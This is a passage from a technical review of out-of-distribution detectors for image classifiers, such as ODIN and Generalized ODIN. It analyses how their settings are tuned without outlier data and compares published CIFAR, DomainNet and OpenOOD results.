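This undermines Liang and colleagues' suggestion that crops were easier to detect because they show only part of a scene. The border seems to account for most or all of the difference. If they used the same files to measure the distance between collections, the border would also have increased the distance between the crops and CIFAR-100. The border doesn't explain why cropped LSUN needed such unusual values of ε, since cropped TinyImageNet had the same border and didn't need them.

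### Detectors with nothing to tune

Techapanurak and colleagues concluded that a detector should have no settings that depend on the outliers. Their method changes the network's last layer, replacing each logit with the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the weights for that class, multiplied by a scale that the network predicts for each image. The largest cosine is the detection score, and there is no temperature or ε to choose after training.

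With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, this method had an AUROC of 96.9% on house numbers, compared with 91.6% for ODIN even with matched tuning. It needs only one forward pass, and took 0.08 seconds for a batch of 128 images, while ODIN took 0.19. But it can't be added to an existing network without training, and it made the classifiers slightly less accurate. The largest drop was for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, from 81.0% to 78.5%.

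### Adversarial examples as tuning outliers

Another answer to the objection is to keep the settings but tune them on artificial outliers made from familiar images. Lee, Lee and colleagues suggested this in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which introduced the Mahalanobis detector. At several layers of the network, that detector measures how far an image's features are from the centre of the nearest class. It perturbs the input as ODIN does and must also learn a weight for each layer, so it has more to tune than ODIN.

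Lee and colleagues proposed replacing the outliers with adversarial examples made from familiar images. Techapanurak and colleagues point out that this introduces a new setting, the size of the adversarial perturbation, with no obvious way to choose it.

The supplementary material tests this idea on the Mahalanobis detector and concludes that it is about as unstable as tuning on real outliers. The individual results are more favourable to adversarial tuning. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detector's AUROC on house numbers was 96.5% with matched tuning, 93.2% with adversarial examples, and 68.9% on average with mismatched real outliers, which is below the baseline. On resized TinyImageNet, the figures were 96.8%, 96.5% and 75.3%. For both DenseNets, adversarial tuning beat mismatched tuning on every collection once the border was removed from the crops.

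The instability is real, though, since the same detector had an AUROC of 72.5% on Food-101, well below the baseline's 84.4%. Adversarial tuning probably works best when the adversarial examples affect the network in the same way as the test outliers.

It is uncertain how far this applies to ODIN. Mismatched tuning did much less damage to ODIN than to the Mahalanobis detector, so ODIN has less to gain. Adversarial examples are also an odd choice of tuning outlier for ODIN, because the step that creates them is roughly the reverse of ODIN's own. The ε that best separates familiar images from these examples may not be the best one for photographs of food.

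### Held-out classes as tuning outliers

The problem also affects detectors newer than ODIN. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several of them on different outlier datasets from OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. A detector's FPR95 varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change. A published ranking may therefore depend partly on which outliers the benchmark's designers chose for tuning.

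Mondal and colleagues propose making tuning outliers out of the training data:

1. Pick some of the training classes at random and train a new copy of the network without them.
2. Treat images from the missing classes as outliers for that copy.
3. Repeat this with other random choices of classes.
4. Find the detector settings that work best on average across all the copies.
5. Use those settings with the original network, which has learned all the classes.

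They also choose how many classes to leave out by comparing results on freshly drawn samples. For CIFAR-10 they tried leaving out one to five classes, with ten random choices for each number, which meant training 50 networks. That is a lot of computation for a method like ODIN, whose main attraction is that it needs no training.

They compared this with tuning on Gaussian noise and on adversarial examples. They present adversarial tuning as an idea from outside outlier detection, although Lee and colleagues had already used it in outlier detection in 2018. The five detectors they compared all use the network's internal features, and ODIN is not among them. The table gives their AUROCs in per cent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with MNIST digits as the test outliers, a case where the differences were especially large.

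| Detector | Settings to tune | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial examples | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| ReAct | 1 | 66.3 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| ASH | 1 | 78.7 | 83.1 | 73.8 |
| VRA | 3 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| PLF | 7 | 51.8 | 76.6 | 78.7 |

Held-out classes helped most with VRA and PLF, the detectors with the most settings. Across the CIFAR experiments, held-out classes gave each of these two its best result on 10 of 12 test collections. Results were mixed for the detectors with a single setting. A detector with few settings can still be unstable. KNN barely changed, but ReAct varied by 11 points and ASH by 9.

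Mondal and colleagues describe their results as generally comparable with those from tuning on OpenOOD's own outliers, which are real images. That is fair for most of the detectors, but some results were about 3 points worse. With ImageNet as the familiar data, PLF's average AUROC on the outliers least like the training data fell from 95.3% to 91.9%.

The original ODIN experiments suggest that held-out classes could be a poor choice for tuning ODIN. For the DenseNet trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, tuning on the other 20 gave settings close to the baseline. For photographs from other collections, the same network needed a temperature of 1,000 and an ε of at least 0.002. Those settings cut its FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 84.4% to 46.3%. Tuning ODIN on the held-out classes would probably have lost most of that improvement in exchange for a 3-point reduction on those classes.

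## Generalized ODIN, 2020: detection without outlier data

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) changes both parts of ODIN so that users can choose the detector's settings from familiar images alone when they don't know which outliers it will meet. It replaces the fixed temperature with a quantity that the network learns to compute for each image, and it sets ε by a rule that needs no outliers. The drawback is that the classifier must be retrained.

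### Confidence as a quotient

A classifier trained only on familiar images gives the probability of each class on the assumption that the image is familiar. Hsu and colleagues write this assumption into the formula. Let d_in mean that an image x is in-distribution. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x)

The left side is what an ordinary classifier estimates. The top of the fraction is the probability that the image is familiar and belongs to class y, and the bottom is the probability that it is familiar at all. Suppose these are 0.09 and 0.1 for an outlier. The classifier then outputs 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, because the image would very probably belong to class y if it were familiar. Either 0.09 or 0.1 would be low enough to identify the outlier, but the classifier's output of 0.9 is useless for detection.

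Unfortunately, the quotient doesn't reveal its parts, since 0.81/0.9 is also 0.9. Hsu and colleagues accept that there is no principled way to learn the two parts without examples of outliers. They build a quotient into the classifier instead, and rely on training to give its parts roughly the right behaviour. In their design, DeConf (for "decomposed confidence"), the logit for class i is

f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

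Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, and training minimises the usual loss.

Both h and g use φ(x), the list of features that reaches the network's last layer. The divisor is

g(x) = σ(BN(w_g · φ(x) + b_g))

A linear layer first computes a weighted sum of the features. Batch normalisation (BN) rescales the sum according to its mean and spread over a batch of images, which speeds up training. The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

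Hsu and colleagues tried three forms of h, each comparing the features with a learned list of weights w_i for the class:

- **DeConf-I** uses the inner product, w_i · φ(x) + b_i, as an ordinary last layer does.
- **DeConf-E** uses the negative squared Euclidean distance, −‖φ(x) − w_i‖².
- **DeConf-C** uses the cosine of the angle between φ(x) and w_i.

The detection score is the largest h_i, with g as an alternative. Dividing h by g does not change the predicted class, because g is positive and the same for every class.

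An invented example with three classes shows what the design could achieve:

| | h | g | Logits | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1 | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 |
| Outlier | 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 |

The softmax scores are identical, but the largest h is 0.8 for the familiar image and 0.4 for the outlier.

DeConf follows the probability formula only loosely. The quotient in the formula is a probability, while the quotient in DeConf is a logit that still has to go through softmax. So h is not strictly an estimate of p(y, d_in | x), and in DeConf-E it is never positive. Hsu and colleagues claim only that h and g tend to behave like the probabilities in the formula's numerator and denominator.

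### What training encourages

Generalized ODIN argues that this tendency arises because training can reduce the loss either by raising h for the correct class or by lowering g. Where training images are dense, h easily becomes large and there is little need for a small g. Where they are sparse, h stays lower and g falls to compensate. If this pattern continues beyond the training data, both h and g will be low for outliers.

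Differentiating the loss L with respect to g makes the argument more precise. If c is the correct class and pᵢ are the softmax probabilities, then

∂L/∂g = (h_c − Σ pᵢhᵢ) / g²

Training lowers g when h_c, the value of h for the correct class, is higher than the weighted average of h over all the classes. For an image that the network already classifies with near certainty, the average is almost equal to h_c, so training almost stops lowering g, which the argument depends on. But if the network badly misclassifies an image, h_c is below the average and training raises g. Training on the hardest images therefore moves g in the wrong direction, at least until the network learns to classify them.

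A more basic problem is that the loss depends only on the quotient, so the two rows of the invented example have exactly the same loss. Training therefore does not directly favor either row for any particular image. Any preference has to come from the limits on what h and g can compute. These limits are tighter for DeConf-C, since a cosine can't exceed 1 and doesn't depend on the length of the feature list. The loss also includes no outliers, so the network's outputs for them are extrapolations. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the structure does not guarantee the intended decomposition.

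### A temperature for each image

Because g divides every logit, it is a temperature that varies from image to image. ODIN's fixed temperature of 1,000 flattens the probabilities, but DeConf's is always below 1 and sharpens them. DeConf uses g during training but omits it from the detection score, which is the largest h. Unlike a softmax score, the largest h depends on the overall level of the class scores as well as the differences between them.

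A cosine classifier needs a low temperature for training to work. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with g = 1 and 100 classes, no softmax probability can exceed about 7%. This probably explains why a cosine classifier with g fixed at 1 detected outliers so poorly in Hsu and colleagues' tests. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and resized TinyImageNet as the outliers, its AUROC was 61.8%, compared with 91.8% for DeConf-C without perturbation. That comparison doesn't show that g has to vary between images, because a suitable constant would also have removed the 7% limit.

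The cosine detector of Techapanurak and colleagues, which Hsu and colleagues call a concurrent report, allows a better test. It multiplies each cosine by a scale s instead of dividing by g:

s(x) = exp(BN(w_s · φ(x) + b_s))

The scale s corresponds to 1/g, which is always above 1, but s can take any positive value. The main difference between the two designs is that Techapanurak and colleagues don't perturb the input. The designs are otherwise nearly the same, and neither applies weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to the class weights in the last layer.

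They adapted the idea from face recognition, where researchers train networks with scaled cosines to compare people who were not in the training data. Those networks usually have an extra layer before the cosines, and leaving it out improved detection. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for a Wide ResNet on resized TinyImageNet.

| Last layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2 | 76.6 |
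| Ordinary logits, learned scale | 95.7 | 88.7 |
| Cosine, scale fixed at 32 | 96.5 | 89.0 |
| Cosine, scale fixed at 64 | 87.1 | 95.7 |
| Cosine, scale fixed at 128 | 62.0 | 94.8 |
| Cosine, learned scale | 95.2 | 91.3 |
| Cosine, learned scale, no weight decay in last layer | 97.7 | 95.8 |

Among the cosine networks trained with weight decay, the best fixed scale beat the learned one on both datasets, so good detection does not require a separate temperature for each image. Learning the scale avoids having to tune it, which matters because the best fixed value depends on the dataset. A scale of 64 was the best fixed value on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 a network with that scale did worse than an ordinary classifier.

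Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also got good results with a constant. Their classifier uses the distances between features and class centres, which it multiplies by 10 during training but not at test time. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, this classifier and an entropy-based score raised the AUROC on TinyImageNet from 77.0% to 92.6%, with no loss of accuracy. Letting the network learn the constant made little difference.

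These results count against Hsu and colleagues' explanation. With a constant scale, no part of the network can serve as p(d_in | x), but detection still improves greatly. Techapanurak and colleagues leave open why their method works.

### Choosing ε from familiar images

Generalized ODIN perturbs the image as ODIN does, but to raise its own detection score, which for DeConf-C is the largest cosine. The rule for the size of the step is

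ε* = the ε that maximises Σ S(x̃) over a set of familiar validation images

Here x̃ is the perturbed image and S is the score. The rule requires no outliers or class labels. Hsu and colleagues tried six values: 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. If these are in the same units as the original ODIN settings, only the smallest is within the range of 0 to 0.004 that Liang and colleagues searched.

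Hsu and colleagues argue that because perturbation tends to raise familiar scores more than outlier scores, an ε that gives familiar images a large increase should be enough to separate the two groups. But the rule maximises the familiar scores and not their distance from the outlier scores. In this invented example, the two aims conflict:

| ε | Average familiar score | Average outlier score | Difference |
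|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.0025 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 0.2 |

The rule chooses 0.005, which separates the groups less well than no perturbation. Hsu and colleagues suggest halving the chosen value in case it is too large, and here that would give the best ε. But one can't tell from familiar images alone whether halving is enough.

The grid leaves out zero, so the rule always selects a nonzero perturbation. Adding zero would hardly help, because a small enough step in the direction of the gradient always raises the score. The rule would select zero only if every other value on the grid were far too large. It therefore could not have selected zero, which worked best for cropped LSUN images on the original CIFAR-10 networks.

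Hsu and colleagues report that perturbation improved the average results on CIFAR-100 for several detectors. Their supplementary results also allow a comparison on CIFAR-10. These are the AUROCs of DeConf-C with a 34-layer ResNet, in per cent, without and with perturbation:

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.4 → 96.0 | 92.6 → 95.3 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 95.6 → 96.1 | 91.8 → 95.9 |
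| LSUN, cropped | 98.4 → 97.2 | 93.3 → 93.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 97.6 → 98.0 | 92.0 → 96.1 |
| iSUN, resized | 97.3 → 97.6 | 91.6 → 95.7 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.6 → 97.8 | 93.6 → 93.2 |

On CIFAR-100, perturbation raised AUROC by about 4 points on each of the resized collections but slightly reduced it on house numbers. On CIFAR-10, the losses slightly outweighed the gains.

Perturbation is also the slow part of the method. Using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Macêdo and colleagues found that perturbation alone took 39 milliseconds on a GPU, compared with 12 for ordinary classification and detection together. On a CPU, the times were 242 and 18 milliseconds. DeConf-C without perturbation needs only one forward pass, so on CIFAR-10 it would be much faster and detect outliers about equally well.

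### Results on the CIFAR benchmarks

Hsu and colleagues compared DeConf-C* with three other detectors that used no outliers for tuning. For detectors marked with an asterisk, they chose ε with the familiar-data rule. ODIN* is ODIN with T fixed at 1,000, and Mahalanobis* is Lee and colleagues' feature-distance detector with equal weights for all layers. The table gives TNR95, the percentage of outliers correctly rejected, for DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over three training runs.

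| Outliers | Baseline | ODIN* | Mahalanobis* | DeConf-C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 25.3 | 56.0 | 63.5 | 87.8 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 22.3 | 59.4 | 82.0 | 93.3 |
| LSUN, cropped | 23.0 | 53.0 | 31.6 | 75.0 |
| LSUN, resized | 23.7 | 64.0 | 82.6 | 93.8 |
| iSUN, resized | 21.5 | 58.4 | 81.2 | 92.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 18.9 | 35.3 | 43.3 | 77.0 |
| Uniform noise | 3.0 | 66.1 | 100 | 100 |
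| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |

DeConf-C* did best on every set of photographs, often by a wide margin. On resized TinyImageNet, it accepted fewer than 7 outliers in 100, compared with about 41 for ODIN* and about 78 for the baseline.

Some of these outliers are easier to detect than they look. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images out of its benchmark because obvious artifacts make them trivial to detect. The cropped images that Liang and colleagues released have the black border described earlier. The house-number images have neither problem, and DeConf-C* rejected 77.0% of them, still far more than the alternatives did.

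ODIN* was much less reliable than the table suggests. Its result on Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 47 points, as three runs would give if one network rejected all the noise and the other two rejected none. On CIFAR-10, ODIN* was often worse than the baseline, although Hsu and colleagues describe it as significantly better. With the DenseNet, its AUROC was lower than the baseline's on five of the six photographic collections. With the 34-layer ResNet, it was lower on all six, and on house numbers it was 63.9%, compared with 87.7% for the baseline.

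An overly large ε could explain this. In the original experiments, CIFAR-100 networks needed larger steps than CIFAR-10 networks, so a rule that favours large steps would harm detection more on CIFAR-10. The high temperature may also have contributed, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

DeConf-C*'s performance also depended on the network. With the 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, its TNR95 on resized TinyImageNet was 76.5%, about 17 points lower than with the DenseNet. In the same test, DeConf-E* reached 84.3% and Mahalanobis* 82.6%. Hsu and colleagues chose DeConf-C as their main variant because it was the most robust in their analysis. That analysis used the same outlier collections as the main tests, so outliers had some influence on the choice of design, though not on ε.

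### Comparison with tuned detectors

Hsu and colleagues also compared their results with those of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector when both were tuned on each outlier collection. All the networks are DenseNets, and the figures are TNR95 percentages.

| Familiar data | Outliers | ODIN, tuned | ODIN* | Mahalanobis, tuned | DeConf-C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 92.4 | 51.9 | 95.0 | 95.8 |
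| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 96.2 | 59.2 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 86.2 | 48.7 | 90.8 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 42.6 | 59.4 | 86.6 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 41.2 | 64.0 | 91.4 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 70.6 | 35.3 | 82.5 | 77.0 |

On CIFAR-10, tuning seems to improve ODIN's score by about 40 points. On two of the three CIFAR-100 rows, however, ODIN* does better without tuning. This is odd because tuning ODIN on the test outliers also allows a temperature of 1,000, and should find an ε at least as good as one chosen without seeing them.

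The likely reason is that the tuned figures come from other networks. Hsu and colleagues copied them from Lee and colleagues, who used the same design and datasets but trained their own DenseNets. Results can vary widely between training runs. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Liang and colleagues' tuned ODIN rejected 55.7% of resized TinyImageNet images, 13 points more than the copied figure. The ranges of ε also differed. So we can't tell from the table how much worse ODIN performs when it is tuned without outliers.

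DeConf-C* beat tuned ODIN on all six rows and tuned Mahalanobis on five, without using any outlier data. These results were with a DenseNet, but Hsu and colleagues note that tuned Mahalanobis did slightly better than DeConf-C* with a 34-layer ResNet.

### What h and g contribute

If g behaved like the probability that an image is familiar, it should be a good detector on its own. Hsu and colleagues tested h and g separately, without perturbation, on the 34-layer ResNet. They also trained CIFAR-100 networks with dropout, randomly removing 70% of the features during training to reduce overfitting. The table gives AUROCs in per cent on resized TinyImageNet.

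| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax score | 87.3 | 75.1 | 73.7 |
| DeConf-I, h | 96.9 | 76.6 | 83.8 |
| DeConf-I, g | 95.5 | 50.1 | 76.5 |
| DeConf-E, h | 96.8 | 95.5 | 84.3 |
| DeConf-E, g | 95.4 | 46.6 | 78.0 |
| DeConf-C, h | 95.6 | 91.8 | 87.0 |
| DeConf-C, g | 86.0 | 51.3 | 75.4 |

On CIFAR-10, g detected out-of-distribution images well in two of the three variants, which Hsu and colleagues consider strong evidence that g is more than a scaling factor. On CIFAR-100, all three versions of g performed close to chance. On Gaussian noise, the g of DeConf-E had an AUROC of 7.8%, meaning it gave a noise image a higher value than an in-distribution image about 92% of the time.

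On CIFAR-100 without dropout, g carried almost no information about these outliers. Hsu and colleagues suspect overfitting, and dropout did bring g well above chance, but it made h worse for DeConf-E and DeConf-C. Both had good h scores without dropout despite the uninformative g, so a successful decomposition into two probabilities can't explain those scores. A simpler possible explanation is that training with distances or scaled cosines produces better features for detection, whatever g represents.

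The new last layer also makes the classifier less accurate when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, DeConf-C lowered the 34-layer ResNet's accuracy from 78.5% to 75.8% and the DenseNet's from 77.0% to 75.9%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. With dropout, the ResNet lost only about one point on CIFAR-100, but detection got worse. Techapanurak and colleagues, whose method reduces accuracy similarly, suggest using the ordinary network for classification and the new one only for detection. This preserves accuracy but requires training and running two networks.

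### Reusing the validation images

Macêdo and colleagues object that Hsu and colleagues used the CIFAR validation images both to choose settings and to test the detector, which may have inflated the results. The description in *Generalized ODIN* supports this criticism, since the familiar images used to choose ε are also the ones whose scores are compared with those of the outliers.

The reuse is a flaw in the experiment, but its effect is probably small. The images are used only to choose one setting from six values, and the rule for choosing it doesn't use TNR95 or AUROC. With thousands of images, another sample from the same distribution would usually lead to the same choice. The reuse is therefore very unlikely to explain a 70-point difference between DeConf-C* and the baseline.

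Macêdo and colleagues argue that the validation images should have come from the training set, which would have left less data for training and probably lowered both accuracy and detection performance. Zhang and colleagues keep the full training set by tuning on 1,000 of CIFAR's 10,000 test images and testing on the other 9,000. They also list Hsu and colleagues among those who chose settings using both familiar and unfamiliar test samples, but Generalized ODIN used only familiar ones.

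### New classes and new styles

In most of these tests, the outliers differ from the training images in both content and appearance. Hsu and colleagues separated these two differences using DomainNet, a collection of larger images in 345 classes and several styles. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on photographs of the first 173 classes (group A) and held out the other 172 (group B) as new classes. Photographs from group B have a semantic shift, meaning new kinds of object in a familiar style. Sketches from group A have a non-semantic shift, meaning familiar kinds of object in a new style, and sketches from group B have both shifts.

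| Outliers | New classes | New style | Baseline AUROC (%) | ODIN* | DeConf-C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, B | Yes | No | 75.1 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| Sketches, A | No | Yes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
| Sketches, B | Yes | Yes | 81.8 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
| Infographics, A | No | Yes | 79.6 | 82.7 | 89.0 |
| Infographics, B | Yes | Yes | 82.1 | 85.3 | 90.9 |
| Quick drawings, A | No | Yes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
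| Quick drawings, B | Yes | Yes | 80.5 | 96.9 | 97.4 |

When only the classes are new, the plain softmax score beats both ODIN* and DeConf-C* by about 5 points of AUROC. Near the usual threshold, all three reject only 14.0% to 15.4% of the new objects. When the style is new, both methods beat the softmax score, and DeConf-C* does best every time. Mahalanobis* does worse than the softmax score on most of these collections, and its AUROC of 53.6% on new classes is barely above chance.

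DeConf-C* had an AUROC of 96.9% on quick drawings of classes it had learned and 97.4% on quick drawings of new ones, so it was responding almost entirely to the style. The near-failure on new classes agrees with Liang and colleagues' test on held-out CIFAR-100 classes, where ODIN made almost no difference.

Rejecting a sketch of a known object is useful for some purposes and not others. It prevents mistakes if the classifier can't recognise sketches. But Zhang and colleagues also run a "full-spectrum" test in which altered images of known classes, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, count as familiar. By that standard, the high AUROC of DeConf-C* on sketches from group A would be a fault.

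### Later tests of Generalized ODIN

Zhang and colleagues retrained Generalized ODIN for their benchmark, which uses separate outliers for tuning and testing. They divide the test outliers into near and far. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the earlier version of the benchmark, near outliers have only a semantic shift, and far outliers also have an obvious change of style or setting. For ImageNet, the newer version groups the outlier collections by how hard they are to detect. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, with the softmax baseline before the arrow and Generalized ODIN after it. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

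| Familiar data | Near outliers | Far outliers | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 → 89.1 | 90.7 → 95.5 | 95.1 → 94.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 → 77.3 | 90.1 → 92.3 | 86.4 → 84.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 → 70.8 | 85.2 → 85.5 | 76.2 → 74.9 |

On CIFAR-100, Generalized ODIN raised the AUROC on far outliers from 77.8% to 85.7%, but accuracy fell from 77.3% to 74.5%. These results confirm an advantage on far outliers for the CIFAR datasets, though a smaller one than in the original tests. The DomainNet pattern recurs on ImageNet, where the method is 5 or 6 points worse than the baseline on near outliers. The advantage on far outliers almost disappears on ImageNet-1K. For methods without an official ImageNet-1K network, Zhang and colleagues only fine-tuned an existing network, so that row may understate what full training could achieve.

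A separate comparison on ImageNet-1K is more favourable to Generalized ODIN. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that it had an average FPR95 of 52.8% over four collections, including textures and photographs of plants and animals. The softmax baseline averaged 77.0% and ODIN 73.0%. The paper's own method, AbeT, averaged 40.0%. It also learns a temperature for each image, but uses an energy score.

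## ODIN in later comparisons, 2021–2026

ODIN needs no retraining, so researchers kept using it for comparison after Generalized ODIN appeared. Liang and colleagues had first tested it mainly on two network designs and a few outlier datasets, tuning it on images from each dataset. Later researchers tested it on other networks and outliers, often with different settings. ODIN usually still did somewhat better than the softmax baseline on outliers very unlike the training data, but it often did worse than the baseline on outliers that resembled the training data. On vision transformers, it did much worse on both kinds.

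### Sixteen pairs of datasets

In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues compared the softmax baseline, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. They trained 34-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). The outliers came from these three datasets and from CelebA (celebrity faces), STL-10 (photographs of objects), TinyImageNet and LSUN.

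In the main test they had no outliers for tuning, so they fixed ODIN's temperature at 1,000 and ε at 0. They ran the Mahalanobis detector on a single late layer, because combining several layers requires weights tuned on outliers. They then repeated the test on networks trained with a tenth of the images, and again with both detectors tuned on outliers. The table gives the number of pairs on which ODIN had the higher AUROC.

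| ODIN compared with | Training images | Fixed settings | Tuned on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | All | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Softmax baseline | 10% | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis | All | 4 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis | 10% | 13 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that no detector is best across datasets. For example, the order of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector reverses when training data is scarce. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis detector's decline to its need for a covariance matrix, which describes how the network's features vary together and is difficult to estimate from few images.

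ODIN's lead over the softmax baseline was more consistent. With ε = 0 and a temperature of 1,000, ODIN ranks images almost exactly by the average logit gap, U1, so this result suggests that U1 is often a better score than the largest probability. The counts don't show how large the differences were. Six of the 16 pairs use the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images from the original ODIN experiments, and artifacts in these images make them easy to detect. But with the full training data, ODIN must have won at least eight of the other ten pairs, even if it won all six of these.

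Two toy datasets show why the ranking of detectors can change. In one, the outliers lie far from both the familiar points and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier assigns them very high confidence, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0%, while a detector that measures distance to the nearest training point has 100%. In the other, the outliers lie close to the boundary, as do a few stray familiar points, and the AUROC is 100% for the softmax score and 32.5% for the distance detector.

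ODIN can't improve on the softmax score when the classifier is linear and has two classes. With two classes, temperature doesn't change how the score ranks inputs. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so ODIN's input perturbation adds the same amount to every logit gap, which also leaves the ranking unchanged.

### How much the best settings vary

For the tuned version, Tajwar and colleagues tried four temperatures and 11 values of ε, and kept the combination with the highest AUROC for each pair. These are some of the best settings:

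| Familiar data | Outliers | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | T = 10, ε = 0 | T = 10, ε = 0.0005 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | T = 10, ε = 0 | T = 100, ε = 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | T = 1, ε = 0.005 | T = 1, ε = 0.005 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | T = 1,000, ε = 0 | T = 10, ε = 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | T = 10, ε = 0.01 | T = 10, ε = 0.1 |
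| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | T = 100, ε = 0.0005 | T = 10, ε = 0.005 |

With all the training images, a temperature of 1,000 was best on two of the 16 pairs, while 10 was best on nine. The best ε was zero on four pairs and ranged from 0.0005 to 0.01 on the rest. It also depended on the amount of training data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the outliers, the best ε was ten times as large for the network trained on fewer images as for the network of the same design trained on all of them, using the same test images.

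A value of ε borrowed from another network could be wrong by a factor of ten. Setting ε to zero is a sensible choice when no outliers are available, because it gives up some possible gain but avoids the harm from a step that is far too large. With ε = 0, ODIN still beat the baseline on most pairs.

The softmax baseline beat tuned ODIN on two pairs with the full training data. This is odd because the search included a temperature of 1 with ε = 0, which is exactly the baseline, so tuned ODIN should never do worse on the same network. The result suggests that some of the compared figures came from different training runs.

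### Several procedures under one name

Published results labelled "ODIN" now come from several procedures. Tajwar and colleagues use a temperature of 1,000 without perturbation. Hsu and colleagues' ODIN* keeps that temperature but chooses the perturbation size, ε, from in-distribution images. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* reuses ε = 0.0014, while the pytorch-ood library defaults to 0.05. Others, including Zhang and colleagues, tune ODIN on a separate set of outliers, as do Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) in *One Model, Many Behaviors*.

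With the perturbation size ε set to 0, ODIN needs only one forward pass, and the result measures the effect of temperature alone. With a fixed, nonzero ε, the result also depends on whether a step size chosen for one network suits another. Tuning on outliers gives ODIN information that the softmax baseline doesn't use, even when the tuning and test outliers differ.

Krumpl and colleagues describe the detectors they study as needing no outliers for calibration, but they tune the ones that have adjustable settings on a validation set that includes outliers. Their comparison therefore shows how well these tuned detectors work when some outliers are available, a more favourable situation than the one they describe.

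### Near and far outliers in OpenOOD

For the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tune ODIN on outliers that they leave out of the test. For the CIFAR networks, they use 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the test set. For the ImageNet networks, they use 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. They keep the settings with the highest AUROC, whereas Liang and colleagues minimised FPR95.

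This is stricter than the original protocol, but the tuning images still resemble some of the test images, because the test set includes other images from TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O. A user who doesn't know what outliers to expect would rarely have tuning images that match them so well.

For CIFAR-10, the near outliers come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far outliers are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near outliers come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other classes, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-selected images. The far outliers are plants from iNaturalist, textures, and images from OpenImage-O.

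The table gives AUROCs in per cent. The "calibrated" column uses the temperature scaling of Guo and colleagues without perturbation. For each dataset, the last column gives a strong detector that also works on an unchanged network. KNN compares an image's features with those of the nearest training images, RMDS is a later form of the Mahalanobis detector, and ASH removes or rescales some of the network's late activations.

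| Familiar data | Outliers | Baseline | Calibrated | ODIN | Strong detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 88.1 | 82.9 | KNN, 90.6 |
| | Far | 90.7 | 91.0 | 88.0 | KNN, 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 80.9 | 79.9 | RMDS, 80.2 |
| | Far | 77.8 | 78.7 | 79.3 | RMDS, 82.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3 | 83.7 | 80.3 | ASH, 82.4 |
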